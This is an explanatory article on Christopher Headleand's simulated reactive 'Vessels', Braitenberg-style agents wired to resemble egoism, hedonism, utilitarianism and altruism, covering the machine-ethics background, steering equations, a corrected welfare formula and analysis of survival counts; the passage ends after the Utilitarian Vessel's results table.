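# Simulating egoism and altruism with simple reactive agents in machine ethics

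## Reactive agents and the bottom-up approach to machine ethics

A reactive agent is a robot or simulated creature that acts on its current sensor readings, without a plan or a model of the future. Fixed rules link its sensors to its motors. One such sensor-motor rule might be "more light on the left slows the left wheel", and an agent may need only two of them. For decades, roboticists and neuroscientists have used reactive agents to study how much lifelike behaviour very simple machinery can produce. A few researchers have since asked whether an agent that does no moral reasoning can act in ways that look selfish or self-sacrificing.

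Christopher Headleand, who wrote his doctorate at Bangor University in Wales, made the most developed attempt. *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters* (Headleand, 2016) describes simulated solar-powered vehicles, called Vessels, wired to behave in ways comparable to egoism, hedonism, utilitarianism and altruism. Headleand presented them as the first reactive model of ethical theories. The Vessels draw on earlier work in machine ethics and on the toy vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in 1984. These two lines of work are harder to combine than one might expect, because much of machine ethics aims at something that a reactive agent by definition lacks.

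### What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics attempts to give computers and robots the capacity to make moral decisions. It is also called machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) introduced it with the example of a runaway driverless train approaching a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. The driverless trains of 2006 took no account of who was on the tracks, and they asked whether engineers could and should change that. In a milder case, Colin Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer classified the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. The consequences would be far more serious if a medical system refused someone an operation.

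Allen and colleagues set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, or free, and ask the more modest question of how to get artificial agents to act *as if* they were moral agents. Their standard is still demanding. They compare an autonomous system that does harm in ignorance with a toaster that catches fire. Neither is to blame, but people who live alongside complex machines need better protection than the machine's blamelessness. They conclude that a system that is to minimise harm must take account of possible harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly. A reactive agent cannot do this, since it does not represent consequences. It might still act as if it were moral, and that possibility is the reason to study it.

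The philosopher James Moor, also in 2006, divided ethical agents into four kinds. Ethical-impact agents merely have effects that matter morally, and Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar. Implicit ethical agents avoid wrongdoing because their designers built them to. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount without representing honesty. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical principles and reason from them. Full ethical agents, such as human beings, can also justify their judgements, and have consciousness, intentions and free will. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) set out Moor's scheme and then concentrate on explicit agents, which they consider the main goal of current research. A reactive agent is an implicit ethical agent at best. Even that label fits awkwardly when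 the designer has made the agent selfish, because Moor's implicit agents are designed not to act badly.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

The usual classification of designs as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid goes back to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which also discusses the different criteria of success that suit each approach.

In a top-down design, the programmer encodes an ethical theory or a set of rules, and the machine uses it to rank the available options. One example is Jeremy, a program from 2005 that applies a hedonistic form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest net well-being. According to Zhong and colleagues, the user enters rough estimates of how much pleasure or displeasure each action would give each person it affects, and how likely that is. Jeremy then recommends the action with the greatest net pleasure.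 Suppose that telling a friend the truth has a 50% chance of giving her 2 units of pleasure and is certain to give someone else 1 unit of displeasure, while staying silent has a 30% chance of giving her 1 unit of pleasure. When each amount is weighted by its likelihood, the truth scores 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 and silence scores 0.3, so the program would recommend silence, and anyone who disagrees can trace the recommendation back to these estimates.

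The problem is that someone had to supply the numbers. Allen and colleagues also point out that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some appear impossible to compute because any action has essentially unlimited consequences.

A bottom-up design contains no such theory. Acceptable behaviour is supposed to arise from simple parts, from evolution or from learning. The 2006 article's examples are genetic algorithms (which breed new generations of candidate programs from the best performers), learning algorithms and associative learning. Wallach (2007) traced the inspiration to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology, theories of learning and the engineering practice of adjusting a system until it does what one wants. He suggested that if evolution hardwired some human moral tendencies, researchers might be able to evolve them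 again in artificial creatures, but he warned that evolving any complex agent inside a computer is difficult.

Hybrid designs combine top-down and bottom-up approaches. For example, the medical adviser MedEthEx starts from established principles of biomedical ethics. A human ethicist gives it training cases, each with the right action and an estimate of how strongly every option satisfies or violates each duty. The program learns from these cases how to weigh the duties against one another, then applies the result to new patients.

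The usual meaning of "bottom-up" has narrowed since 2005. Zhong and colleagues define bottom-up approaches as those in which machines learn and imitate ethical behaviour from human examples, mostly, they say, through machine learning. They group these approaches under case-based reasoning, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, none of which covers a hand-wired controller. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, and its example is Delphi, a language model that learned to predict moral verdicts from 1.7 million human annotations. Headleand's Vessels have almost nothing in common with Delphi and are bottom-up only in the older, wider sense.

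They are also a slightly odd case of "bottom-up" in the older sense. Headleand begins each design with a named ethical theory and then looks for wiring that produces results resembling it. The theory guides the designer but is not represented in the agent. Whether to call that bottom-up is partly a matter of taste, and Zhong and colleagues admit that their own classification of designs involves subjective judgement.

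This difference in meaning affects how the standard objections apply. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the objection that bottom-up models offer no transparent justification for what they do. In a large neural network, even the cause of a given verdict is hard to find. In a reactive agent the cause is easy to see, since the whole mechanism may be very small. But a wire that slows a wheel explains a movement without justifying it, so the objection about justification still stands. Headleand concedes in general terms that bottom-up systems lose some of the clarity of top-down ones and are harder to predict, which would be a serious matter if a driverless car killed pedestrians and a person had to account for its actions.

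The other complaint is more philosophical. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) reports the argument that purely bottom-up machine ethics commits a fallacy by inferring what ought to be from what is. An action is not acceptable just because a million people judge it to be, and Delphi's critics made a similar point. The objection in its original form does not apply to a hand-wired agent, because the agent learns nothing from human judgements and its designer decides how it will act. But anyone who watched a population of such agents thrive and concluded that people ought to live the same way would commit the same fallacy.

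### Reactive control and the frame problem

The engineering case for reactive agents comes mostly from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A typical robot of the early 1980s sensed its surroundings, built an internal model of them, planned a sequence of actions in the model, and only then moved. Brooks dropped the central model and built robots in layers, each of which connected sensing to action on its own. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, a layer above it made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and a higher one could override the output of a lower one. The robot did not need a detailed map of the room, because it could always sense the room again.

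Brooks's robots are not strictly reactive, because their layers hold a little internal state, such as timers. Later work took up his broader claim, which Headleand summarises as the view that the reactive approach could be a model for all natural forms of intelligence. Headleand contrasts this with the view of more cognitively oriented researchers, who regard purely reactive systems as weak examples of artificial intelligence.

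Reactive agents are attractive partly because planning runs into the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which consequences and facts are relevant to an action without examining them all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known illustration in 1984. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. The robot has in its memory the fact that the bomb is on the same wagon, but it has not inferred that moving the wagon will move the bomb. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. It has deduced that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The designers build a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it stays outside the room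 because it is still identifying the thousands of consequences it should ignore.

The difficulty is acute for moral theories. Utilitarianism appears to require an agent to work out how everything it might do would affect everyone in the future, usually from incomplete information. Headleand says that almost all of the standard theories run into the frame problem, including deontology, which judges actions by whether they conform to duties or rules. He also raises the question of how far ahead an agent should look. If it considers only effects in the next minute or the next year, it needs some reason to think that the important effects fall within that period.

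He proposes that a reactive agent could avoid this problem because it predicts nothing. But it may only shift the problem to the person who chooses its wiring. Which of these happens depends on how reactive agents compare with agents that look ahead.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) is a series of thought experiments about imaginary machines that become more complicated from chapter to chapter. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, describes the method as synthetic. Braitenberg started with a mechanism and asked what behaviour would follow, whereas psychologists normally start with an existing creature and try to work out the mechanism behind its behaviour. If a mechanism produces the behaviour of interest, it is sufficient for that behaviour and a candidate explanation of it, although real animals may produce the behaviour in some other way.

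The simplest vehicle, type 1, has one sensor and one motor, and drives faster when the sensor reading rises. Types 2 and 3 have left and right light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each with its own wheel. The wires can run straight back, so that each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, or they can cross. They can also either excite the motors, so that more light speeds up the wheels, or inhibit them, so that more light slows the wheels. Combining these options gives four vehicles.

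To see what they do, one needs two equations. Call the speeds of the wheels vL and vR, and the distance between them the wheelbase. The vehicle's forward speed v and its turning rate ω are

v = (vL + vR)/2

ω = (vR − vL)/wheelbase

The vehicle's forward speed is the average of its two wheel speeds. It turns towards the slower wheel because the faster one covers more ground. The turning rate, ω, is in radians per unit of time and is positive when the vehicle turns left.

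A type 3a vehicle has uncrossed, inhibiting wires. In this example, each wheel runs at speed 10 in the dark and loses one unit of speed for every unit of light, so vL = 10 − sL and vR = 10 − sR, where sL and sR are the sensor readings. If a lamp ahead and to the left gives readings of sL = 6 and sR = 4, the left wheel runs at 4 and the right wheel at 6. The forward speed is (4 + 6)/2 = 5. With a wheelbase of 2, the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at (6 − 4)/2 = 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, per unit of time.

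The vehicle keeps turning until the readings match, then drives straight ahead. As it approaches the lamp, the readings rise and the wheels slow down, and it stops in front of the lamp when the readings reach 10. The constant 10 cancels out of the turning rate, which is (sL − sR)/2, so steering depends on the difference between the readings. The vehicle's speed depends on their average.

A type 3b vehicle has crossed wires but is otherwise the same. The right sensor now controls the left wheel and the left sensor controls the right wheel, so vL = 10 − 4 = 6 and vR = 10 − 6 = 4. Forward speed is still 5, but the turning rate changes from 1 to −1, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp.

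Changing the wires from inhibiting to exciting also reverses the turn, and it reverses how the speed changes near the lamp. The table shows all four vehicles at two moments, one with readings of 6 and 4, and one with readings of 9 and 8, when the lamp is closer but still to the left. For types 2a and 2b, each wheel's speed equals the reading that drives it.

| Type | Wires | Readings 6 and 4 | Readings 9 and 8 | Braitenberg's nickname |
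|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | uncrossed, exciting | speed 5, turn −1 (away) | speed 8.5, turn −0.5 (away) | fear |
| 2b | crossed, exciting | speed 5, turn +1 (towards) | speed 8.5, turn +0.5 (towards) | aggression |
| 3a | uncrossed, inhibiting | speed 5, turn +1 (towards) | speed 1.5, turn +0.5 (towards) | love |
| 3b | crossed, inhibiting | speed 5, turn −1 (away) | speed 1.5, turn −0.5 (away) | explore |

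At readings of 6 and 4, types 2b and 3a move identically. Closer to the lamp, type 2b accelerates and may hit it with some force, while type 3a slows down and stops. Type 2a rushes away from the light and comes to rest somewhere dark. Type 3b lingers near a lamp, then drifts off and speeds up as the light fades, which takes it to other parts of its world.

In the dark, a vehicle with exciting wires stays still, while one with inhibiting wires moves at full speed. A type 3a design would therefore suit a creature that has to find lamps and then stay beside them. Headleand developed his Vessels from a type 3 vehicle.

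"Fear" and "love" describe how the movement of these machines looks to an observer, and nothing inside the machines corresponds to either. Braitenberg chose the words partly to show how readily people attribute minds to mechanisms. The plug-in robot in the Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality* illustrates this. Each motor has an exciting and an inhibiting input, and during a week of open days in Zurich, school pupils aged 12 to 16 moved the cables between inputs, shone a torch at the vehicle and recorded what it did.

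Later chapters of *Vehicles* describe more complex vehicles, up to type 14. Headleand finds hints of ethics in two of these vehicles. Type 11 learns which of its actions provoke reactions from other vehicles, and so develops something like a code of conduct. Type 14 acts in its own interest, and he thinks one could read it as a kind of ethical egoist. But he notes that Braitenberg's descriptions become vaguer as the vehicles become more complex, and that most researchers who have built vehicles have kept to types 2 and 3.

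### When a vehicle reaches the light

The worked example makes type 3a look certain to arrive. For a general answer one has to treat the motion as a set of differential equations, and the roboticist Rañó did this in papers of 2009 and 2014. Pequeño-Zurro, Shaikh and Rañó (2019), in *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking*, restate the model and extend it. Let S be the strength of the light at the vehicle's position (x, y), θ its heading, δ the gap between its sensors and d its wheelbase. Let F be the function that turns a sensor reading into a wheel speed, which for type 3a falls as the light grows. In the example above, F(s) = 10 − s. If the sensors are close together, the standard vehicle obeys

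dx/dt = F(S) cos θ

dy/dt = F(S) sin θ

dθ/dt = −(δ/d) × (the slope of F towards the vehicle's left)

According to the first two lines, the vehicle moves in the direction it faces, at speed F. The third line is the steering rule. When the light is stronger on the left, F falls towards the left, so the slope is negative and the minus sign turns the vehicle left.

The vehicle can stop at the brightest point only if F is zero there, so the wiring has to match the lamp. With F(s) = 10 − s, the vehicle stops at a lamp whose light peaks at 10. If the peak is 8, the vehicle still has a speed of 2 when it gets there and drives over the spot. If the peak is 12 and the wheels cannot run backwards, it stops short of the lamp, where the readings reach 10.

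How the vehicle reaches the lamp depends on where it starts and on the shape of the patch of light. Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues study a patch that is symmetrical about two axes. A vehicle that starts exactly on one of the axes and faces along it has equal readings on both sides, so it goes straight. It reaches the lamp if it starts facing it, but keeps moving away if it starts facing directly away, because nothing in the wiring distinguishes the two cases. This second path is unstable, and in their simulations a vehicle that starts facing away from the lamp but off the axes does turn round.

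A vehicle that starts slightly to one side of the direct line weaves across it. To check whether the weaving dies down, the authors examine the eigenvalues of the equations near that line, whose real parts are negative when small deviations shrink. For the standard type 3a, the real parts are negative during the approach. The formula also shows that the weaving dies down faster when the sensors are farther apart relative to the wheelbase. This does not fully prove that the vehicle arrives, because the coefficients change as it moves, and in such systems negative real parts at every instant do not strictly guarantee stability.

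Rañó proved that the motion of type 2b, which speeds up near its target, can become chaotic, so that tiny differences in starting position lead to entirely different paths. He and a colleague later used this chaotic motion in a simulated robot that had to cover an area, where it did better than a random walk.

The 2019 paper introduces a type 3a vehicle that also responds to how fast each reading is changing. In simulation, it reaches the source sooner and weaves less. It is no longer strictly reactive, since measuring a rate of change requires comparing the current reading with an earlier one.

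All of these results concern a single vehicle with noise-free sensors and a stationary light. They provide little evidence about how a crowd of vehicles would behave if they blocked one another's way to the light.

### Four meanings of egoism and altruism

Ethical egoism is the theory that each agent ought to do what best serves its own interest. Psychological egoism is the claim that people always ultimately act from self-interest. Ethical altruism is the theory that each agent ought to serve the interests of others without regard to its own. Behavioural altruism is conduct that benefits others but leaves the agent worse off, whatever the motive.

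A reactive agent has no motives and no theory about what it ought to do, so only behavioural altruism could apply to it literally. Even that requires some measure of what the agent gains and loses. A bare Braitenberg vehicle has no such measure, because it loses nothing by missing the lamp. Headleand's Vessels have one, because each has a battery that runs down away from the light.

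## Self-interested agents competing for light

Headleand tested his Vessels in what he called the Two Lights experiment, looking for the simplest mechanism whose behaviour an observer could describe as ethical. One light is the resource, a lamp in the simulated world where Vessels charge their batteries. The other is the valence light, a lamp on top of each Vessel that shows how well the Vessel is doing, from red for pain to blue for pleasure.

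Headleand's first two designs are selfish. The Egoism Vessel steers to the nearest resource and stays there. The Hedonism Vessel does the same, but moves away when another Vessel hits it. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain matter when deciding what to do. In its most common form, hedonistic egoism, each agent should maximise its own pleasure. Headleand found no earlier attempt to build an artificial hedonist. Because the two theories are so close, and the two Vessels differ only in how they react to being hit, comparing them is a good way to find out how much of the result comes from selfishness and how much from the Vessels' mechanism.

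He published part of the work with his supervisors, Llyr ap Cenydd and William Teahan, as *Towards ethical robots* (2016), a conference paper whose abstract mentions only egoism and altruism. The thesis covers the longer series of designs. It describes the Vessels in terms of wires, switches and lamps, as Braitenberg described his vehicles, but the Vessels existed only in simulation.

### The Vessel and its world

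Headleand added a bump sensor on each of the four sides, a battery, solar cells and the valence light to the body of a Braitenberg type 3 vehicle. The solar cells work only in the strong white light of a resource, so a Vessel cannot charge from its neighbours' valence lights. It charges faster the closer it is to the resource.

He ran the experiment in NetLogo, a program for simulating many simple agents at once. NetLogo divides a flat world into square patches and time into steps called ticks. This world was 26 patches wide and 26 high, and it wrapped, so a Vessel that drove off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge instead of getting stuck against a wall.

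Each simulation had 15 Vessels of a single type. Headleand chose this number by trial because it let the Vessels interact without overcrowding the world. Each Vessel was the size of one patch, so all 15 covered about 2% of the floor. For each type, he ran 200 simulations with one resource, 200 with two and 200 with three, each lasting 10,000 ticks. He reported the survival count, which is the average number of Vessels that still had charge at the end. He calls a Vessel with an empty battery "dead", and he concedes that survival is not an ideal measure of ethics, though it gives a number to compare.

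How the Vessels sense light affects how the results should be read. Each light sensor covers a sector 60 degrees wide and 5 patches long, pointing 45 degrees outwards from one of the front corners. Headleand used NetLogo's *in-cone* command, which, according to its reference page, returns the set of agents inside the sector. This set contains no information about brightness. To slow down gradually, as Braitenberg's type 3a vehicle does, a Vessel would need a further rule, perhaps one based on distance, and the thesis does not give one. Taken literally, the angles also leave a gap of 30 degrees straight ahead in which neither sensor registers a lamp. A Vessel could still find its way, since a lamp that drifts to one side comes back into a sensor's sector. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess at this part of the program, and also at the Vessels' speed, charging range and rate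 of battery drain.

Headleand also prevented Vessels from passing through one another. NetLogo's *Programming Guide* explains that its moving agents are points that take up no space, even though they look solid on the screen. They can pass through one another unless the programmer forbids it. Under Headleand's rule, a Vessel involved in an impact stops moving until the obstruction clears.

This rule matters because the Vessels compete for space near the light. As he describes it, charging depends on a Vessel's distance from the resource, and nothing suggests that Vessels cast shadows or use up the light. A Vessel parked beside a lamp therefore takes no light from the one behind it, and one Egoism or Hedonism Vessel can harm another only by getting in its way.

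### The welfare value

The colour of the valence light depends on the welfare value, V. The thesis gives it as

V = 0.5 × (d − r)/(R − r) + (p − 0.5) − b

The symbols have the following meanings:

- d is the Vessel's distance from the resource.
- r is the distance at which the light reaches full strength, so that moving closer brings no further benefit.
- R is the greatest distance at which the Vessel can still charge.
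- p is the charge in the battery, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full).
- b is 0.5 if another Vessel has hit this one, and 0 otherwise.

A value of +1 makes the lamp pure blue and −1 makes it pure red. Headleand compares being near the resource to eating, a battery more than half full to contentment, a battery less than half full to hunger, and a collision to trauma.

The first term of the formula contradicts this description. As a Vessel moves away from the lamp, d grows and so does d − r, which means that the printed formula gives a Vessel more welfare the farther it is from the light. The text says the opposite. Replacing d − r with R − d removes the contradiction:

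V = 0.5 × (R − d)/(R − r) + (p − 0.5) − b

Suppose that r = 1 and R = 5, and that a Vessel with a 60% charge is 2 patches from the lamp and nothing has hit it. The printed formula gives 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.1 = 0.225, and the corrected one gives 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.1 = 0.475. If only the distance changes, to 4 patches, the printed value rises to 0.475 and the corrected value falls to 0.225. A collision subtracts 0.5 in either version. At a distance of 2, it would lower the corrected value to −0.025, slightly on the red side of neutral.

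The correction is supported by a picture in the thesis that shows Hedonism Vessels crowded around a lamp, each labelled with its welfare. The ones in the middle have a value of 1. The corrected formula gives this value for a fully charged Vessel at distance r that nothing has hit, while the printed formula gives 0.5. The simulation therefore probably used the right formula, and the mistake is in the write-up. The mistake would be easy to make, because (R − d)/(R − r) equals 1 − (d − r)/(R − r), and leaving out the "1 −" produces the printed version.

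Either version also needs limits on the first term that the thesis does not state. Headleand says that V always lies between −1 and +1, but this is true only if the first term stays between 0 and 0.5. With r = 1 and R = 5, the first term of the corrected formula would be −1 for a Vessel 13 patches from the lamp, and with an empty battery the Vessel's welfare would be −1.5. Presumably the program holds the term at 0 beyond R and at 0.5 within r.

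None of this changes the survival counts of the Egoism and Hedonism Vessels, because neither design responds to its own welfare value or to another Vessel's. V only sets the colour of the lamp. The sign matters more for later designs, which have a sensor that detects their neighbours' valence lights.

### The Egoism Vessel

The Egoism Vessel is wired like type 3a, which steers to a lamp and stops there. Its bump sensors are not connected to its motors. Headleand thought egoism was arguably the simplest theory to simulate because the Vessel needs no wiring to monitor the state of others.

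To an observer, the Vessel looks entirely self-interested. It drives to the nearest resource and stays there while another Vessel runs out of charge behind it. According to Headleand, staying serves the Vessel's interest because moving would risk taking it farther from the light. But the Vessel stays because the light has switched off its motors. It does not weigh the risk of moving, and it would stay even if there were none.

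The average number of survivors out of 15 Vessels was 7.2 with one resource, 8.8 with two and 9.0 with three. Adding the second resource saved 1.6 Vessels on average, and adding the third saved only 0.2. These figures do not support Headleand's claim that the number of survivors is proportional to the number of resources. If it were, two resources would have kept 14.4 Vessels alive on average, and three would have been enough for all 15.

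The thesis's text and pictures make egoism look more successful than the averages do. In the picture with three resources, only two Vessels have died, and the caption says the vast majority survived, but on average six died. The picture with two resources shows four deaths, compared with an average of 6.2. The pictures may come from early in a run, or from runs that went unusually well. Either way, the averages are better evidence of how the design performs.

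Headleand describes three ways in which Egoism Vessels fail. Some die behind a wall of parked Vessels that surrounds the resource. Others head for the nearest resource even though it is full and there is room at another, which he calls short-sighted. And some never get near a resource, because they meet head-on and stop. Each is then the obstruction that the other is waiting to see cleared, so neither moves again. In one picture, five Vessels have died like this in the top left and bottom right corners. (On a wrapping grid the corners of the picture meet, so this may have been a single jam.)

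Such a jam might also get worse over time. In the pictures, dead Vessels stay where they stopped, and the thesis does not specify whether living Vessels can drive through them. If they cannot, each death leaves a permanent obstacle.

### The Hedonism Vessel

The Hedonism Vessel is an Egoism Vessel with its bump sensors connected to its motors. A hit from behind briefly speeds up both wheels, and a hit from the front runs them in reverse. A hit on one side speeds up one wheel, which turns the Vessel away from the blow.

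The equations for Braitenberg's vehicles show how this works. Suppose both of the Vessel's wheels are at speed 0, its wheelbase is 2, and a bump changes a wheel's speed by 2. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Hit on | Left wheel | Right wheel | Forward speed | Turning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rear | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 | moves forward |
| left | +2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | turns right |
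| right | 0 | +2 | 1 | +1 | turns left |
| front | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | backs away |

When a late arrival runs into the back of a parked Vessel, the parked one reflexively moves forward if it has space, which leaves room behind it. Headleand says that this makes the Vessels look courteous. They pack more tightly around the lamp, and more of them get close enough to charge. Grains of rice also pack more tightly when their jar is shaken, so the packing alone does not show that the Vessels are considerate.

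A Vessel also loses very little by giving way. A parked Vessel usually faces the lamp, so a push from behind tends to move it towards the light. The Vessels give way to one another inside the charging zone but stay there because their light sensors keep steering them towards the lamp.

The Hedonism Vessels survived in greater numbers in every setting:

| Average survivors out of 15 | One resource | Two resources | Three resources |
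|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism Vessel | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonism Vessel | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Difference | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Headleand calls the hedonists' survival rates with two and three resources very high. At 71% and 76%, they are higher than the egoists' 59% and 60%, but about a quarter of the Vessels still died. One reason may be that the Hedonism Vessel also heads for the nearest resource, whether or not it is full. Another may be the front reflex, which reverses both wheels equally. Two Vessels that met exactly head-on in the dark would back away in a straight line, then drive forward and meet again. Most collisions are probably less exact, but the reflex does not clear every jam.

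### The inner circle and the outsiders

When Hedonism Vessels crowded around a single lamp, they separated into two groups that behaved differently, although Headleand had not designed them to. The first to arrive, which he calls the inner circle, took the places nearest the light, where they charged well and hardly moved. The later arrivals, the outsiders, twitched, circled the others and pushed inwards. The outsiders' welfare was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in the runs he watched, only outsiders died.

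Occasionally an outsider pushed through a gap into the middle, which generally forced out a Vessel already there. The newcomer then slowed to a stop and looked calm, while the Vessel it had displaced became restless. Headleand compares this to social classes and social climbing. In an interview for the BBC's *Meet the 'ethical' robots that behave like penguins*, he described the Vessels at the edge as "panicked and swerving" and said that watching such agents leads people to anthropomorphise them. He also said he was not claiming the robots were ethical, only that they could sometimes look that way to an observer.

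All the Vessels have the same wiring, so the two "classes" must come from position. Close to the lamp, strong light nearly stops the wheels, and a Vessel moves only when bumped. Farther out, the light is weaker and the wheels keep turning, so the Vessel drives into the ones in front, its reflexes push it away, and the light draws it back. This repeated cycle of steering and bumping looks like agitation to an observer. When two Vessels exchange places, they also exchange behaviour, as expected if position explains the difference.

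The welfare figures need similar care because the formula includes closeness to the lamp, so a Vessel in the middle scores higher than an equally charged one at the edge. Under the corrected formula, an outsider at the very edge of the charging zone with a welfare of 0.3 has a battery that is 80% full if nothing has just hit it, and even a full battery would give it only 0.5. Collisions lower the figure further, and outsiders are always colliding. A low welfare value at the edge therefore need not mean that a Vessel is about to die. The deaths are better evidence that the outsiders were worse off, since they do not depend on how Headleand chose to define welfare.

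### How much of the difference is selfishness?

A natural reading of the table is that egoists die because they are selfish and hedonists do better because they make room for others. Headleand leans towards this reading when he puts the hedonists' better survival down to their "social-like" behaviour.

The first step is to check whether the difference could be due to chance. The thesis reports only averages, not how much the counts varied between runs, but the averages limit how much they could have varied. A count between 0 and 15 with an average of m has a variance of at most m × (15 − m), which it reaches when every run ends with either all of the Vessels alive or none. For egoists with one resource, this maximum is 7.2 × 7.8, or about 56, so the standard deviation is at most 7.5. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error (the typical error in an average of 200 runs) of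 at most 0.53. The limit is 0.50 for hedonists and 0.73 for the difference between the two averages.

The actual difference, 2.8, is nearly four times as large. With two and three resources, the differences are about 2.7 and 3.5 times their largest possible standard errors. So if the runs were independent, chance is unlikely to explain the hedonists' advantage. The egoists' rise from 8.8 to 9.0 is much less certain. Even if the standard deviation was only 2, its standard error would be 0.2, as large as the rise, so the third resource may not have helped the egoists at all.

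Shortage of light does not explain the deaths well either. A single resource kept an average of ten Hedonism Vessels alive, so three should have had ample room for 15 Vessels unless the lamps were very close together. Yet six egoists died with three resources, a worse result than hedonists had with one. If the main problem were that the first arrivals kept scarce light to themselves, the gap between the two designs should also have closed as resources were added, but it went from 2.8 to 1.9 and back up to 2.4.

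A better explanation is that many of the egoists got stuck. Some of this blocking fits the idea of selfishness, since a Vessel parked by the lamp keeps charging while the one behind it dies. But in a head-on jam in open space, both Vessels lose everything. An agent that served its own interest would back up and drive around, so Egoism Vessels that die this way do so because they are bad at looking after themselves, rather than because they are selfish.

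The Hedonism Vessel's reflexes address both problems. Backing away from a frontal hit can clear a jam, and moving forward after a hit from behind opens up space near the lamp. The survival counts combine the two effects, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Still, they show that a population's survival can improve considerably without any concern for others, since a Hedonism Vessel has no information about its neighbours except that something has touched it.

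Two simple tests could help separate the effects, though the thesis reports neither. One is to give the Egoism Vessel a single extra reflex that makes it reverse and turn slightly after a frontal hit, without changing the rest of its wiring. If its survival count rose close to the hedonists', jams would account for most of the difference. If the count hardly changed, the way Vessels pack around the lamp would be the more important factor. The other test is to record where each Vessel died, because deaths in open space and deaths behind a wall of parked Vessels have different causes.

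## Agents that respond to the distress of others

The Hedonism Vessel detects its neighbours only when they run into it. Headleand's next two designs, the Utilitarian Vessel and the Altruism Vessel, keep its light-seeking wiring and bump reflexes and add a sensor for valence lights, so that one Vessel's welfare can drive another's motors. The Utilitarian Vessels survived in greater numbers than either selfish design, while the Altruism Vessels did worse than all the others. Headleand attributes the difference to a single change in the wiring, but the version he simulated had two changes.

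### The empathy sensor

The empathy sensor is a colour sensor on top of the Vessel. Red light, which signals pain, sends more power to both motors, while blue light, which signals pleasure, slows them down. A Vessel therefore tends to rest among contented neighbours and keeps moving among suffering ones. In Headleand's example, a parked Vessel blocks another from the lamp. The blocked Vessel's battery runs down and its valence light turns red, which sets the parked Vessel in motion, so that it seems to an observer to be making room.

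In the simulation, a formula stands in for the coloured light. The sensor covers every Vessel within m = 5 patches, including the one that carries it. A Vessel at distance d gets the weight

w = 1 − d/m

and the empathy value is the weighted average of the welfare values, h, of all the Vessels in range:

empathy = Σwh / Σw

A neighbour one patch away has a weight of 0.8, and one at the edge of the range has a weight of 0. The Vessel's own weight is always 1, because it is at distance 0 from itself.

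Since this is an average, ten neighbours with a welfare of −0.5 have the same effect as one, if the Vessel counts nobody else. Real lamps would behave differently, because ten red lights are brighter than one. Adding up the weighted values instead would change the strength of the push, but never the sign of the result. The thesis does not give the rule that turns the empathy value into wheel speed.

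The empathy value also contains no information about direction. It adds the same amount to both wheel speeds, which changes the Vessel's forward speed but not its turning rate. The Vessel therefore cannot steer away from a sufferer, or even tell whether the sufferer is in front or behind. The push tends to drive a parked Vessel over the lamp and out the other side. Once the lamp is more than about 75 degrees off the Vessel's heading, neither light sensor registers it and the wheels run at full speed, as they do in the dark, so a brief push can send the Vessel a long way.

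### One Vessel under three rules

The two designs differ in whose welfare they count. Suppose a Vessel has a welfare of 0.8. One neighbour, at distance 2, has a welfare of −0.5, and another, at distance 4, has a welfare of 0.6. The neighbours' weights are 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Suppose also that the Vessel stays put when its empathy value is positive and drives off when it is negative.

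| Whose welfare counts | Calculation | Empathy value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| itself and all neighbours | (0.8 − 0.3 + 0.12)/1.8 | 0.34 | stays |
| all neighbours | (−0.3 + 0.12)/0.8 | −0.23 | moves |
| only neighbours at or below zero | −0.3/0.6 | −0.5 | moves |

The top row shows the rule that the Utilitarian Vessel follows. The middle row shows the altruist as Headleand first describes it, with a shield between the agent's sensor and its own valence light. The bottom row shows the altruist he simulated.

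In the bottom row, only one neighbour counts, so its weight cancels out. The empathy value would be −0.5 whether that neighbour was one patch away or four. Distance therefore matters only when at least two sufferers have different levels of welfare.

Counting itself does not protect a Vessel that badly needs charge. Where the light is at full strength, the corrected welfare formula reduces to the battery charge for a Vessel that has not been hit. In the company described above, the neighbours contribute −0.18 to the sum, so a Vessel with more than 18% charge stays and one with less, such as a nearly empty newcomer, drives off. Headleand reports the opposite, that Utilitarian Vessels typically left only when they had a reasonable charge. Timing may explain the difference, because by the time the Vessels outside have run low enough to turn red, the ones inside have usually been charging for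 a while.

### The Utilitarian Vessel

Utilitarian Vessels had the best survival counts of the four designs in every setting.

| Average survivors out of 15 | One resource | Two resources | Three resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism Vessel | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonism Vessel | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarian Vessel | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
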